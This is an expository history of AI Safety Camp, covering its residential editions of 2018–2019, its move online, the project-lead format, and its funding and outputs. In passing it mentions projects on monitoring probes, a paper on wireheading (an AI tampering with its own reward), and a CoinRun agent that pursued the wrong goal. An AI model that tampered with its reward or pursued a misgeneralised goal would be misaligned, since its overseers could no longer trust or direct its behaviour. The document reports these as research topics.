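# How AI Safety Camp's Format Changed, from Residential Camps to Online Project-Led Editions

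## What AI Safety Camp is and which formats it has used

AI Safety Camp (AISC) is a non-profit programme in which small teams of volunteers, many of them students or early in their careers, spend a limited time on one project aimed at reducing the risks of advanced artificial intelligence. It has run eleven editions since April 2018. The first three were each a gathering of about ten days at one venue in Europe. The latest four ran online for three months or more, and people joined a project that someone else had proposed and would lead.

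AI safety researchers study how AI systems could do serious harm, including harm their makers neither intend nor notice, and how to prevent it. Some of the work is technical. For example, one project announced for AISC11, the AI Safety Camp edition that ran from January to April 2026, set out to learn when "probes" (simple classifiers that monitor a model for worrying behaviour) fail on new data. Other work concerns rules and institutions. Another AISC11 team planned to simulate a market in permits for large training runs, with a regulator who cannot see everything the firms do. The field's most serious concern is existential risk, meaning human extinction or a comparably permanent catastrophe.

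The EA Forum's *AI Safety Camp*, a topic page on the effective altruism movement's discussion site, describes programmes for students and early-career researchers who want to work on reducing existential risk from AI. LessWrong's *AI Safety Camp*, the matching page on a sister site, describes them as for "diversely skilled researchers" instead of students, and this broader wording fits recent editions better. Erik Leklem, who was on an AISC11 project about public movements for responsible AI, commented under an AI Safety Camp fundraising appeal that he was leaving a US government career in national security and international affairs to work on AI safety. The appeal also mentions newcomers from law and hardware design.

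In a late 2024 fundraiser, AI Safety Camp (AISC) called itself "part incubator and part talent funnel". A talent funnel brings newcomers into a field and lets them find out whether they suit it, while an incubator starts projects that may outlive the programme. In a testimonial for the fundraiser, Ariel Gil wrote that his organisation, AI Standards Lab, began as an AISC project, and guessed that without AISC he would have taken at least a year longer to find full-time work in the field. The organisers chose this testimonial, so it shows what they hoped for more than what usually happens. The two aims can call for different formats, because a funnel needs many places for beginners, and an incubator needs good project ideas and people who will continue them after the programme ends.

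The range of projects has also widened. AI Safety Camp announced AISC10 as an "online research program" but dropped the word "research" when it announced AISC11, though its homepage still called the camp a research programme. The projects listed for AISC11 included a YouTube channel of short videos about loss of control over AI, and a project that recruited local organisers for Stop AI, an activist group that demands a permanent ban on artificial superintelligence.

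AI Safety Camp's overview of its editions lists six organisers for the first: Nandi Schoots, Linda Linsefors, Tom McGrath, David Kristoffersson, Remmelt Ellen and Anne Wissemann. It lists Ellen for every edition up to AISC10, though only in an advising role for AISC2. Linsefors is listed for AISC1 and then not again until AISC8, the edition in which project leads took over.

### Five choices that make up a format

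A camp's format is determined by where people work, how long and how intensely they work, who proposes the research problems, who selects the participants, and who guides the team.

Editions have taken place either at a shared venue or online, and the online setup has changed over time. The overview gives the location of AISC4 as rooms in Lifesize, a video-call service, and of AISC5 and AISC6 as Zoom rooms. From AISC8, the listed locations include shared documents and the chat service Slack, with one main Zoom room. In the earlier online editions, participants worked together in calls, while in the later ones they mostly work at their own hours and write to each other, with a weekly meeting to coordinate.

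A residential camp starts with part-time online preparation and ends with a research sprint of about ten days of full-time work. Project-led editions spread part-time work over a longer period. AI Safety Camp asked team members for at least 10 hours a week in AISC8, at least 5 in AISC9, and 10 again in AISC11, according to the AISC11 homepage. Over the fifteen weeks of AISC11, that comes to roughly 150 hours, compared with 80 hours for a ten-day sprint at eight hours a day, not counting preparation. Over the same fifteen weeks, the AISC9 minimum comes to about 75 hours, so an online edition of that kind could require no more total work than a residential camp.

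Participants, mentors, and project leads have all proposed problems for teams to work on. A mentor is an established researcher who sets a team's problem or supervises its work from outside the team. A project lead (the organisers said "research lead" when the role began in 2023) proposes a project and then works on it with the team. In its call for AISC11 leads, AI Safety Camp required all of them to be active participants in their own projects.

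Organisers can select participants themselves, through applications or invitations, or leave the choice to project leads. Since AISC8, organisers have decided which leads to accept, so they still control which problems appear on the public list, but each lead chooses their own team. In its call for AISC9 leads, AI Safety Camp wrote, "We want you to suggest the projects!" and promised that leads could choose who joined.

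Guidance is the hardest of the five to trace in the record, because a team can take advice from several people at once. The feedback forms for AISC4 and AISC5 included a rating for "Mentors + getting feedback", so outside researchers were already commenting on teams' work before mentors chose any of the problems. Project leads now guide the teams. Under the AISC11 call, leads of research projects needed previous research experience, such as a year of a PhD or an earlier AI safety research programme, and more senior researchers were also welcome.

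A camp could have different people set the problem, pick the team and advise it. Since AISC8, a single project lead has done all three, which distinguishes the current format from earlier ones at least as much as the move online does.

### The eleven editions

| Edition | Dates | Place | Source of the projects | Who picked the teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISC1 | 12–22 April 2018 | Las Palmas, Gran Canaria | Participants | Participants |
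| AISC2 | 4–14 October 2018 | Louti, near Prague | Participants | Participants |
| AISC3 | 26 April–5 May 2019 | Madrid | Participants | Participants |
| AISC4 | 1–10 May 2020 | Online, instead of Toronto | Participants | Participants |
| AISC5 | 23 January–30 May 2021 | Online | Participants | Participants |
| AISC6 | 15 January–5 June 2022 | Online | Mentors | No clear record |
| AISC7 | 9–18 October 2022 | Louti, near Prague | No clear record | Organisers, by invitation |
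| AISC8 | 4 January–18 June 2023 | Online | Project leads | Project leads |
| AISC9 | 13 January–25 April 2024 | Online | Project leads | Project leads |
| AISC10 | 11 January–20 April 2025 | Online | Project leads | Project leads |
| AISC11 | 10 January–27 April 2026 | Online | Project leads | Project leads |

The dates up to AISC10 come from the organisers' overview. The AISC11 dates come from a third-party events list, Applied Cognitive Oversight Tracker's *AI Safety Camp 11 (AISC11)*, and match the January-to-April period the organisers announced.

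The entries for AISC1 to AISC5 in the last two columns are inferred, because the overview doesn't list who proposed the problems in those years. It does include participants' ratings of "topic generation" and "team formation", which would be odd things to ask about if the organisers had assigned both. In a one-sentence description that AI Safety Camp was still using in 2023, new collaborators "discuss and decide on a concrete research proposal" and then prepare as a team, which also supports the inference. For AISC6, the overview lists mentors as picking the topics and has a rating for "team selection" instead of team formation, but it doesn't specify who made the selection.

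The listed dates also don't cover the same phases in every edition. For AISC1 to AISC4 they cover only the sprint of about ten days, although participants also rated a preparation phase. From AISC5 they span months and probably include the preparation, so the difference between ten days in 2020 and four months in 2021 is smaller than it looks. Some of AISC8's five and a half months went on recruitment. Its entry starts on 4 January 2023, but people could still apply to join teams until 19 January, and the organisers gave themselves until 1 March to answer the last applicants.

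The five choices behind the format changed at different times, and some changes were later reversed. AISC4 replaced the venue with video calls but kept the ten-day sprint, and participants apparently still chose their topics. AISC5 ran over a longer period, and AISC6 had mentors choose the problems instead of participants. After three online editions, AISC7 returned for ten days to Louti, where AISC2 had met. Instead of taking open applications, the organisers invited a dozen people, one of whom worked remotely. Three months later, AISC8 was online again, now with project leads.

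The AISC7 retreat looks more like an addition for a selected few than a short-lived attempt to bring back the open residential camp. According to a note beside the AISC6 funding in the overview, the money was also meant for this retreat, so the organisers had planned an in-person meeting alongside an online edition in the same year.

### Where the facts come from

Most of the available information about the camp's formats comes from the people who ran it. The overview is the most useful single document because it has a similar entry for each edition up to AISC10, with dates, organisers, applicants, costs and average ratings. It is also unfinished and has gaps. The organisers sent out no feedback form after AISC7. The AISC10 entry repeats the costs and ratings of AISC9 exactly, under a reminder to fill them in later, so those numbers are not results for AISC10. Some small details also conflict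 with the organisers' posts. The overview lists sixteen teams in AISC8, while the closing post lists fourteen, and it gives the end of AISC9 as 25 April 2024, when the published programme had four days of final presentations starting that day.

Forum posts by the organisers are dated, so a 2023 call for applications shows what they told applicants before anyone knew how the edition would go. But nearly all of these posts were written to recruit people or raise money, which affects their tone. AI Safety Camp's *AISC9 has ended and there will be an AISC10* opened with the claim that the edition had "as usual" been a success. Three months earlier, Ellen had published a post about the lack of funds titled "This might be the last AI Safety Camp". Both may well be accurate, but posts like these present the organisers' reasons for changing the format and seldom include arguments against them.

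There are few outside accounts of the camp. The EA Forum page lists a May 2022 essay by Charlie Steiner, grant write-ups by the Long-Term Future Fund, and a January 2024 impact assessment by the consultancy Arb Research. The fund gave the camp money, and AI Safety Camp commissioned the assessment. Even the two topic pages that introduce the camp to newcomers list Ellen as their latest editor.

### The twelfth edition

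The organisers were raising money for AISC12 while AISC11 was still running. In *12th Edition of AI Safety Camp*, a proposal on the crowdfunding site Manifund, Ellen asked for $90,000, with a minimum of $20,000 and a closing date of 6 March 2026. The proposal had no pledges in late January. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which regularly funds work on existential risk, had promised to match donations dollar for dollar until the end of March, with up to $90,000 in matching funds still available. With full matching, $90,000 in donations would have come to $180,000, the top of Ellen's proposed budget.

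That budget is the closest thing to published terms. The first $126,000 would cover AISC12's basic running costs, including organisers' salaries and up to $1,000 per project for tools and computing. More money would let the organisers plan further ahead, and with the full sum they would look for an additional organiser. The budget doesn't include stipends, which some earlier editions offered participants. In the proposal, the organisers also promised to check the assumptions behind each research project more strictly during the application process, and said they were interested in incubating projects in neglected areas, "particularly for slowing down AI development". AI Safety Camp's parallel appeal on the donation site Every.org had raised $20,000 of $110,000. There is no record of whether the Manifund proposal reached its minimum.

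The best sign that the edition is going ahead is a third-party list, cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026), dated 4 November 2026. It lists team applications for AI Safety Camp as opening on 13 November and closing on 29 November. It does not number the edition, but the dates fit the camp's calendar. Team applications closed on 17 November for AISC10 and on 23 November for AISC11, and both editions began the following January.

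No call for AISC12 project leads has been found, although one would normally have appeared by September; the calls for AISC9 and AISC10 went out in September 2023 and August 2024. The organisers have also not publicly stated the edition's hours, length or number of projects. In earlier project-led editions, they opened team applications only once the leads' plans were ready. If they have kept to that order, the 13 November opening date for team applications means that they have already accepted the AISC12 leads, and the list of projects will be the first public source for these details.

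## The residential camps of 2018 and 2019

Linda Linsefors, a theoretical physicist who had been studying AI safety online for about a year, wanted collaborators. In November 2017 she went to Effective Altruism Global London, an effective altruism conference, looking for a way to find them that would also help others in her position. After talking with people in the corridors, she had a rough plan to rent a venue and invite others to try doing research together. This account comes from *The first AI Safety Camp & onwards*, the organisers' report on the first camp, which Linsefors and a co-author posted by early June 2018.

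Tom McGrath, a maths PhD student at Imperial College London, overheard Linsefors describing the idea at an office hour of the Open Philanthropy Project, a large grant-maker. She met Remmelt Ellen, the operations manager of Effective Altruism Netherlands, while couchsurfing, and they set up a Facebook group and a form for anyone interested. Nandi Schoots and David Kristoffersson found the group and came to the first organisers' call. The core team was complete within a week. Its members were all volunteers who worked by chat and video call from different countries. Linsefors and her co-author thought the team might have been unusually dedicated because each member had come forward unasked. To avoid long discussions, the team made a point of quickly deciding on the next step and who would take it.

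### What the organisers planned

By early February 2018, McGrath, Ellen, Linsefors and three others had posted a detailed proposal, *AI Safety Research Camp* (2018). They reasoned that few experts in AI safety had time to train newcomers, so the programme had to use expert time sparingly. Participants would therefore propose the projects themselves. Advisors from AI safety organisations would help refine the proposals at the start and comment on draft papers at the end, in one or two sessions of several hours at each stage. The organisers expected, from informal enquiries, to find people willing to do this much, but they doubted that advisors would make an ongoing commitment.

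The organizers planned for about twenty participants in teams of three to five. From April to July 2018, the teams would explore their questions online for five to ten hours a week, mostly on their own schedules, with one weekly meeting to share progress. In July or August, everyone would spend two weeks together turning that exploration into first drafts of papers. The online part would have totaled 65 to 130 hours over thirteen weeks, roughly as much work as two weeks of full days.

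They argued that people can explore a question at different hours and in different places, but that finishing a project is hard and takes intensive communication, which is easier in person. They also thought a full-time period with a fixed beginning and end would be easier to manage for someone with a job or a degree to finish. Meeting would also let people on different projects talk to each other and form connections that lasted beyond the camp.

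To show how this would work, they described an imaginary team interested in interruptibility, the problem of building an AI system that people can safely stop. The team members find each other by reading one another's research proposals. They test several approaches in a gridworld, a small simulated grid in which a learning agent moves around. Advisors point out which approaches won't work, and one introduces the team to an engineer at the AI company DeepMind. At the camp, the team solves technical problems that it couldn't solve while working part-time and remotely, then writes a draft. A workshop at a large machine-learning conference later accepts the paper.

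The organisers thought a poor choice of research question was one of the most likely ways for the plan to fail. A good question had to be tractable in a short time, close to existing work (such as the "open questions" at the end of a recent paper), and easy to divide among several people. They acknowledged that these criteria favour small extensions of earlier research over new approaches, but accepted this partly because they wanted to produce new researchers, who could take on riskier work later.

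The organizers also set targets specific enough to check. By the end of the camp, they wanted three out of five teams to have initial results and a first draft that the advisors found promising. They also wanted at least three draft papers that the research community considered promising within six months, and at least three participants to have found funding or a research role in AI safety or strategy within a year.

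### How a pilot became the full camp

The April camp in Gran Canaria was planned as a small test of the format before the full camp. The organisers had first thought of running the full camp in July in Berlin or the UK, and by February they favoured the EA Hotel, which Greg Colbourn was planning in Blackpool as a place for people to live and work together. Maia Pasek, of a group called Crow's Nest, suggested Las Palmas in the Facebook group. It was cheap and pleasant, and people there could look for a venue, so the organisers decided to try the format there first. Colbourn made a cancellable booking for an apartment with room for twelve. Pasek died before the camp began, and Karol Kubicki did most of the work on the venue.

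Then 32 people applied, and most of the applications were good. The organisers booked an entire hostel instead of the apartment and moved the edition planned for July forward to April. This left them three fewer months to plan, and by their own account they were short of time at every step. They rushed documents and spent too little time comparing venues, and afterwards they wrote up their mistakes in a 14-page internal document.

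The decision also cut the months of online work to about six weeks and replaced the two-week camp with the ten days that the organisers had set aside for the rehearsal. None of the later residential camps returned to the longer version, so the organisers never tested the plan they had first argued for.

Four donors paid the camp's total cost of €11,572. Lotta and Claes Linsefors gave the most, and the other donors were the Centre for Effective Altruism, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (which works on the theory of AI alignment), and Colbourn.

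### From interview to closing ceremony

The organisers interviewed every applicant by video call. About thirty people applied, the organisers accepted about 80–90% of them, and about twenty came, but the two records differ slightly. Linsefors and her co-author report that 32 people applied and 25 were accepted, four of whom couldn't come, which leaves 21. AI Safety Camp's overview lists 31 applicants, 27 acceptances and 20 participants. A late acceptance or a last-minute withdrawal could explain the differences, as could the organisers who did research at the camp, if only one record counts them. Twenty people filled in the feedback form, which matches the overview but would also fit 21 participants if one of them skipped it.

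Next, the organisers asked accepted applicants to list the topics they wanted to work on. Over a series of calls, five teams formed around the most popular topics. Applications had closed on 12 February and the camp opened on 12 April. If the six weeks of preparation ran until the opening, the interviews and team calls had to fit into little more than two weeks.

Teams prepared for the camp on Slack, in calls and sometimes in person, so that nobody would need to spend the camp reading papers. Each team decided how to use the preparation time. Some divided up the reading, while others wrote research proposals and sent them to senior researchers, including Victoria Krakovna, Stuart Armstrong and Owain Evans.

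The camp itself followed this programme:

| Day | Programme |
|---|---|
| 1 | Arrival, opening ceremony |
| 2 and 3 | Team research |
| 4 | Presentations of research ideas, half day off |
| 5 | Team debugging, research ducking in pairs, team research |
| 6 | Hamming circles across teams, team research, research ducking in pairs |
| 7 | Day off |
| 8 | Team research |
| 9 | Team research, a participant's talk on AlphaZero, career circle |
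| 10 | Team research, final presentations, closing ceremony |
| 11 | Feedback form, departure |

In research ducking, one person explains a research problem aloud while another mostly listens. The name comes from programmers' habit of explaining a bug to a rubber duck. In a Hamming circle, a small group helps each member in turn with their most important problem. AlphaZero is DeepMind's program that taught itself chess, shogi and Go.

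The organisers thought of the camp as three arcs (days 1 to 4, 4 to 7 and 7 to 11). In each, the workload rose and then fell so that teams could work hard without burning out. Seven of the eleven days included team research, but only days 2, 3 and 8 were entirely devoted to it. At eight hours a day, teams spent at most 56 hours on their projects, plus any evening work, which is well short of ten full working days.

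Some of the remaining time went to support sessions on days 5 and 6, which were meant to help teams overcome obstacles. A few participants found them surprisingly useful, but the sessions took daytime hours away from research, so Linsefors and her co-author advised future organisers to make them optional and hold them in the evening. The two writers had no such doubts about the activities that participants organised themselves on the dining-room blackboard, such as morning yoga, beach walks and the AlphaZero talk.

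Ben Sancetta and Anne Wissemann were available to help with personal or team problems. Both had experience from workshops of the Center for Applied Rationality, a non-profit that teaches reasoning techniques. Only a handful of participants asked for a one-on-one talk, and some of them just wanted to vent to someone who wouldn't mind.

### What the organisers wanted to fix

The organisers had accepted people on condition that they found a team, which left participants unsure whether they had a place. This happened because the organisers hadn't settled the order in which to choose people, topics and teams. They could choose people first and build teams around them, choose topics first and then decide who joined which team, or form teams first and let them pick a topic. Each order has a drawback. If organisers choose people first, they may accept someone whose interests match nobody else's.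 If they choose topics first, they need topics before they have the people who are supposed to propose them. At the first camp the organisers tried to do everything at once. Linsefors and her co-author thought this had worked acceptably but that participants deserved a clearer process.

The same circularity affected the search for advisors, many of whom were slow to answer emails. If the organisers waited until the teams had topics, an advisor might not reply in time. If they wrote earlier, they would bother many senior researchers whose specialities turned out not to match the topics. In the end, the organisers left teams to approach the advisors the organisers had found. The proposal had been too optimistic in assuming that short, well-timed requests would be easy to arrange.

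A five-person team working on irrationality split in two because one of its topics was too small for the whole team. The organisers recommended limiting teams to four people.

Most of the original organisers were exhausted after the first camp and did not intend to lead another one soon. A second camp could only go ahead if other people took over, and some of the participants did.

### Results against the targets

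Within about a month, the organisers could report some results. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, had given the bounded rationality team money to continue its work. The Gridworld team had published a blog post and was preparing to contribute its code to Safety Gridworlds, DeepMind's public collection of test environments. A team called Safe AF was writing a paper. At least two participants had changed their career plans towards AI safety, and eight more said they felt more motivated or more confident about doing research. Many of the others had already been junior researchers or had made up their minds about their careers before they came, so the camp had limited room to change their plans.

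Linsefors and her co-author compared this with two of the proposal's three targets. They counted the target for funding and research roles as already met, apparently because of Christiano's grant, the only case they named. On the target of three promising papers, they said it was too early to tell but that success looked plausible. They didn't mention the third target, that three of the five teams would have a promising draft on the last day of the camp. The camp seems to have missed it, since only one paper was in preparation weeks later.

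The paper target also looks doubtful in hindsight. AISC's list of outputs from all editions has one paper from the first camp, *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* by James Bell, Linsefors, Caspar Oesterheld and Joar Skalse of the Safe AF team. It deals with learning agents whose rewards depend on what others predict they will do. The team started the paper at the camp and published it in December 2020, more than two and a half years later, though the proposal had allowed six months for promising drafts. NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences, accepted it for a spotlight presentation in 2021, a strong result for a team that formed over a few calls. The only other entries from the first camp are the Gridworld team's software and a blog post, and one author estimated that about a quarter of the work on the post took place at the camp. The list includes only work that participants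 report, so some drafts may be missing.

### Prague, October 2018

Participants from the first camp organised the second with the Czech Association for Effective Altruism, which also took over the money left from Gran Canaria. Johannes Heidecke was the main organiser. The other organisers included Jessica Cooper, who had been on the Gridworld team, and Wissemann, who stayed on from the first camp. The association also ran a summer school on AI alignment in Prague that August, and the organisers took care to keep the two separate. A commenter on *Human Aligned AI Summer School*, a summary of the school's talks, explained that the school had lectures and coffee breaks, while the camp had a lot of time for independent research, little structured programme and no talks by senior researchers.

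Participants still proposed the topics, prepared online in teams, and then met for ten days at no charge. Preparation grew from six weeks to seven, in groups of three to five. The organisers also began accepting a long blog post or a code repository from teams, as well as a paper.

The camp had grown by the Prague edition, for which the organisers interviewed 44 of 57 applicants and accepted 37, of whom 27 came. They worked in ten teams, averaging fewer than three people each. Participants would have preferred larger teams. Of the 21 who filled in AISC's feedback form, fourteen said the ideal size was four and five said three. One said four was sensible because someone would probably drop out. Another said the best insight of the camp was how much two people could get done in barely seven days.

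When asked how they would describe the camp to a friend, several participants compared it to a hackathon, an event where teams build something in a few intensive days. One wrote that it was like a maths camp, except that "you get a team to work on something great". Another said to expect "presentable, but not publishable results" and added that someone who chose their project well would want to carry on with it. The participant meant this as praise, although such results were more modest than the papers in the original proposal.

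Participants rated the weeks of preparation before the camp 3.33 out of 5, much lower than the 4.48 they gave the sprint at the camp itself. Ten of the 21 found the preparation not intense enough, and only two found it too intense. Some found maths hard to do over the internet, and one team fell out of step because members were travelling, moving house or busy. Others asked for regular calls, small compulsory deliverables or a weekly report, and one suggested that most teams should perhaps choose a leader. A few liked the freedom, including one who was glad that the organisers had left the team to manage itself.

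The organisers had reasoned that teams could explore a question remotely but would need to be together to finish the work. At Prague, however, many teams struggled during the remote preparation. One participant took the opposite view to the organisers, saying that being in the same place was vital for reaching a shared understanding but not for the actual work, though programming projects might differ. It isn't clear from the replies whether distance caused the teams' difficulties. The preparation was also part-time and loosely organised, and people found it easy to put off, so more structure might have helped as much as meeting in person.

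Forming teams from participants' ideas still caused confusion. Going by the replies, participants wrote up topic ideas, discussed them in Zoom calls and voted, and the organisers then sorted people into teams by their preferences. Several people didn't understand the process until it was over. One thought the vote had left out some of the more important topics. Another was put on a team whose members had nothing in common except that their preferences didn't fit anyone else's, and found it very hard to work without a shared subject. Others recommended that organisers avoid teams in which nobody had proposed the topic, and that each topic have a clear research question before people chose. One participant said many proposals described an interesting area without saying what the team would try to find out, and had avoided some teams for that reason. Overall, participants rated topic generation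 lower than at Gran Canaria and team formation higher.

Advice also remained uneven. One team had detailed comments from three advisors. A participant on another team had expected more support from senior researchers based on their interview, and another wrote that it was hard to find anyone to ask about AI strategy.

Ten days was about right for some participants and too long for others. Of the seventeen who answered a question about diminishing returns, seven reported few or none, and one of those seven was sad to stop. Others began to tire after two, three or four days. One felt finished after the first presentation and lost momentum, and another wanted to leave by day seven. Several slept badly. The camp included hikes, a puzzle hunt, one-to-one conversations and a night of research, and more than one participant said the days off had kept them going.

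Living and working with the same people also made some problems harder to escape. One participant shared a room with a team member who had abandoned the project, and another reported frustration with a teammate for much of the camp. These seem to have been exceptions, since 17 of the 21 gave their own team a 4 or 5 out of 5. But the organisers reworded some complaints more neutrally to protect people's privacy before sharing the form, so the public version may understate the friction.

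### Madrid, and other groups running camps

The Madrid camp in spring 2019 kept the same format, with several weeks online followed by nine days together. At least five of its eight organisers, including Heidecke, David Lindner and Brandon Perry, had been on teams in Prague. The camp received 69 applications, and 28 people attended, working in nine teams. Seven of the people accepted were organisers.

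In the Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2019* (2019), which explains the fund's grants, Oliver Habryka recommended $25,000 for the Madrid camp. He saw few opportunities in Europe for people who wanted to work on AI alignment, and thought the camp was cheap for what it might achieve. But he worried about its residential side, because reviews he had read suggested that conflict between participants had hurt many of them. He considered a serious conflict the most likely way for the grant to do real harm. Nicole Ross, a colleague at another grant programme, had similar concerns. She added that the camp might put off very talented people if they had a bad time there or found the other participants much weaker than themselves.

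The Madrid camp didn't go as well as the Prague one. In the overview, AI Safety Camp later described it as probably its least well-organised edition. In conversations, some of the more advanced participants gave mixed reactions, and one experienced researcher concluded that the camp was "on the edge of fundable". The organisers gave no reason. It may have mattered that several of them were trying to run the camp while doing research in it, but that is a guess.

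Prague is also better represented in the output list, where eight of its ten teams have at least one entry, compared with four of Madrid's nine. Prague's entries include two papers, one on AI governance and policymaking and one on detecting corrupted reward signals. Madrid's include a paper on wireheading, in which an AI system tampers with its own reward instead of doing its task. Some entries are only loosely connected to the camps. The organisers noted in the list that Jan Kulveit's post on how human values work, an entry for Prague, probably owed little to his work there because he had been busy with other things during the camp.

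Organisers hoped from the start that others would copy the format. In the 2018 proposal they imagined camps in places with a strong need for AI safety research but no local experts, such as China. Linsefors and her co-author invited experienced organisers to run their own edition in 2019 if they kept to the general format and a high standard. In the same post they announced a camp at the EA Hotel in Blackpool for about March 2019. The overview lists no Blackpool edition, and Madrid was the only camp that spring.

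Two groups developed the residential format further after Madrid. One applied to the Long-Term Future Fund for a fourth camp, in which participants would meet for three or four days to generate projects and form teams, work online for several weeks, and then meet again for a retreat of six or seven days. This would have addressed both of the early camps' recurring problems, because participants would have chosen topics and teams in person, with experienced researchers present. It also meant giving up the idea that the opening phase could happen remotely.

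In the Long-Term Future Fund's *August 2019* (2019), the write-ups for the following round, Habryka recommended $41,000 for this plan, although he was less certain about it than about any other grant he recommended that round. His main doubt was whether newcomers received enough feedback. He credited every Prague team with producing something, but it seemed to him that no alignment researcher had commented on any of it. He thought the new format would help. After approving the grant, he admitted that some of what he had heard about the camp was actually about the summer school, so he knew even less about the camp than he had thought.

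The organisers renamed the project the AI Safety Research Program, and it ran from October 2019 to March 2020 with a workshop near Oxford and a retreat near Prague, according to the AI Safety Research Program's *AISRP 2019* page. AI Safety Camp doesn't count the program among its editions. Its fourth edition came from a second group, which wanted to hold a camp in Toronto. One of that group's organisers, Sebastian Kosch, had been on a team in Madrid. The call for participants, *Apply for AI Safety Camp Toronto 2020*, described the three previous European camps as successful and offered free attendance, room and board. The organisers extended the application deadline to 19 January 2020.

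## The move online in 2020 and the decision to stay there

The Toronto camp was to be the first in North America. Kosch addressed *Apply for AI Safety Camp Toronto 2020* to early-career AI researchers and people hoping to switch into AI safety from another field. He promised them "real, publishable research" on technical or policy questions, and said the Long-Term Future Fund would pay for room and board. The fund had granted the organisers $29,000 in November 2019, its third grant to the camp. In *Payout Date*, Habryka (2019) gave mostly the same reasons as for the earlier grants. He added that he had since asked more past participants about the camp, that their answers were "quite positive", and that he had come to think such programmes mattered more than he had first believed.

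In one place Habryka titled the AISC4 grant "AI Safety Camp #5", presumably because he counted the AI Safety Research Program as the fourth camp.

Thirty-six people applied, about half as many as for Madrid. The organisers interviewed 31 and accepted 32, so at least one person got in without an interview for this edition.

### From Toronto to video rooms

The organisers do not seem to have published when or why they cancelled the venue. In its overview, AI Safety Camp labels the edition "Virtual (Toronto pivot)" and gives no reason. The closest thing to a record from the time is Richard Möhn's *Predicted AI alignment event/meeting calendar* (Möhn, 2020), which he updated every month. In the version of 18 April 2020, he listed the in-person event as cancelled and wrote that the organisers were "doing their best putting together a virtual camp". He also noted that many of the year's events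 had gone virtual because of COVID-19.

It is therefore safe to attribute the change to the pandemic, although the explanation comes from an observer. The timing is less certain, but Möhn probably recorded the cancellation in March, because he marked the entries he had changed in each update and the Toronto entry is unmarked in April. That would have given the organisers about six or seven weeks to plan an online camp.

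Other AI safety events moved online in the same month. CHAI, a research centre at the University of California, Berkeley, held its annual workshop by video for around 150 people, up from 90 the year before (CHAI, 2020). Linsefors had planned an unconference (a meeting whose participants provide the sessions) in Blackpool, which she ran online instead. She kept the format but shortened the days, because calls tend to be more tiring than meeting in person and people in more time zones could then join during their daytime.

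AISC4 kept the camp's ten-day length, running from Friday 1 May to Sunday 10 May 2020, the same Friday-to-Sunday pattern as Madrid. Participants apparently still chose their own topics and teams. Interviews and the preparation phase had been remote since 2018, so they did not need to be moved online. Participants rated the preparation phase 3.83 out of 5, compared with 3.85 at Madrid. The pandemic changed only the last ten days, the part the founders had thought people most needed to spend together.

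For those ten days, participants met in Lifesize rooms instead of at the venue. The organisers no longer had to provide beds or meals, but replacing the conversations people have over dinner was harder. New questions on the feedback form show what the organisers were worried about. They covered the technology, how productive participants had been, and how likely participants were to ask for help from someone on their own team or on another team.

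Participants rated the technology highly, at 4.17. They were about as happy with the socialising as the Madrid group had been (3.39 against 3.31), though they were much more willing to turn to a teammate than to someone on another team. The socialising score is a little surprising for an online camp. People may have judged the socialising by lower standards, or those who most wanted company may have dropped out when the Toronto event was cancelled.

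The form can't show whether the online sprint worked as well as a residential one. Participants in the first three camps rated the research sprint itself at 4.50, 4.48 and 4.23, but the overview has no such rating for AISC4 or any later edition. The new productivity question scored 3.33, with no earlier figure for comparison.

The organisers also noted the views of four more advanced participants. Two were very happy working with their teams, and two guessed that the camp had been a better use of their time than what they would have done otherwise. The other views are unclear from the notes.

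One of AISC4's six teams had three members and tested how well reward learning carries over to new situations, using computer games with levels that a program generates anew each time. In reward learning, an AI system infers its goal instead of receiving a fixed score. Another team had four members, including Adam Shimi, and wrote a series of posts about what it means for a system to be goal-directed. Conceptual work like this might be expected to suffer most from distance, yet the team wrote a lot. However, Shimi had been working on the subject before he applied, and Ellen thought he would probably have written about as much without the camp.

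### The money left over

The overview lists a planned budget of $40,253 for the Toronto camp and $40,014 in funding received. The fund's grant covers $29,000 of that funding, and the overview doesn't list the source of the other $11,014. The online camp cost $11,162, leaving $28,852 unspent.

The $11,162 total comes to $465 for each of the 24 participants. If the same 24 had met in Toronto on the planned budget, each place would have cost nearly $1,700. The overview gives only a total, so it is unclear what the money paid for. An online camp has no venue or food to buy, but some of the money could have gone on deposits for Toronto, software or paying organisers.

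The organisers then ran AISC5 without raising new money. They budgeted $13,433 from the remainder and spent $10,191. After two online editions they still had $18,660, nearly half of what they had received for a single camp in Toronto.

The leftover money made another online edition easy, but the organisers could probably also have afforded a modest residential camp in Europe, had people been able to travel to it. The Madrid camp had cost about €21,000, which at the exchange rates of the time was less than the $28,852 they had left.

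### AISC5, an edition planned for remote work

AISC5 was the first edition that the organisers planned as online from the beginning. It ran for about eighteen weeks, from Saturday 23 January to Sunday 30 May 2021. Teams worked throughout and presented their results at a final online weekend that everyone attended. There may also have been an opening weekend, since AISC5 started on a Saturday, but the organisers left no public programme of the whole edition. Their one-sentence description of the camp still had teams preparing online first and then doing their research in "intensive coworking sprints", but the sprint was now much shorter and no longer required anyone to take ten days off.

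Charlie Steiner, an independent alignment researcher, estimated in 2022 that each project took about a hundred hours of work, but he did not separate the editions. Over eighteen weeks, that is between five and six hours a week, within the five to ten hours the founders had planned for the online phase of the first camp. In effect, AISC5 extended the preparation phase to fill most of the edition.

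Lengthening the preparation was risky, because many participants at Prague had found it slack. The ratings can't show whether AISC5 solved the problem. The overview gives the intensity of the preparation in AISC5 as 4.06, down 0.09 from the previous edition, but it gives the same score and the same drop for AISC4. The two entries can't both be right, since an unchanged score would show no drop. Somebody probably copied the line and forgot to update it.

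The organisers do not appear to have explained the longer format when they introduced it. They probably chose it because ten full days of video calls are tiring, as Linsefors had assumed when she shortened her unconference, and because there was less to gain from packing the work into one block once nobody was travelling. A residential camp has to be short because every extra night takes money and holiday, while an online team can meet once a week for months with almost no expense or time off.

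#### Six teams or twelve

The overview lists twelve teams for AISC5, but when the organisers published the teams' own summaries in June 2021, they wrote that six had formed. Six is almost certainly right. The summaries name 23 team members, including Max Chiswick, who was also an organiser. The other 22 match the number of participants in the overview, and twelve teams would have averaged fewer than two people each. The overview's total of about 134 teams across the first ten editions includes the mistake, so it is six too high.

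The six teams had three to five members each, and four of them also listed an outside collaborator. Two of these collaborators were research mentors, though the teams still worked on their own topics.

All six teams built or tested software. One team studied what happens when a trained agent keeps its skills in a new setting but pursues the wrong goal. They used CoinRun, a game in which the agent has to reach a coin, usually at the far end of the level. When they moved the coin to random places, the agent ignored it and ran to the end of the level. They published a paper that was accepted by a workshop at the machine-learning conference ICML.

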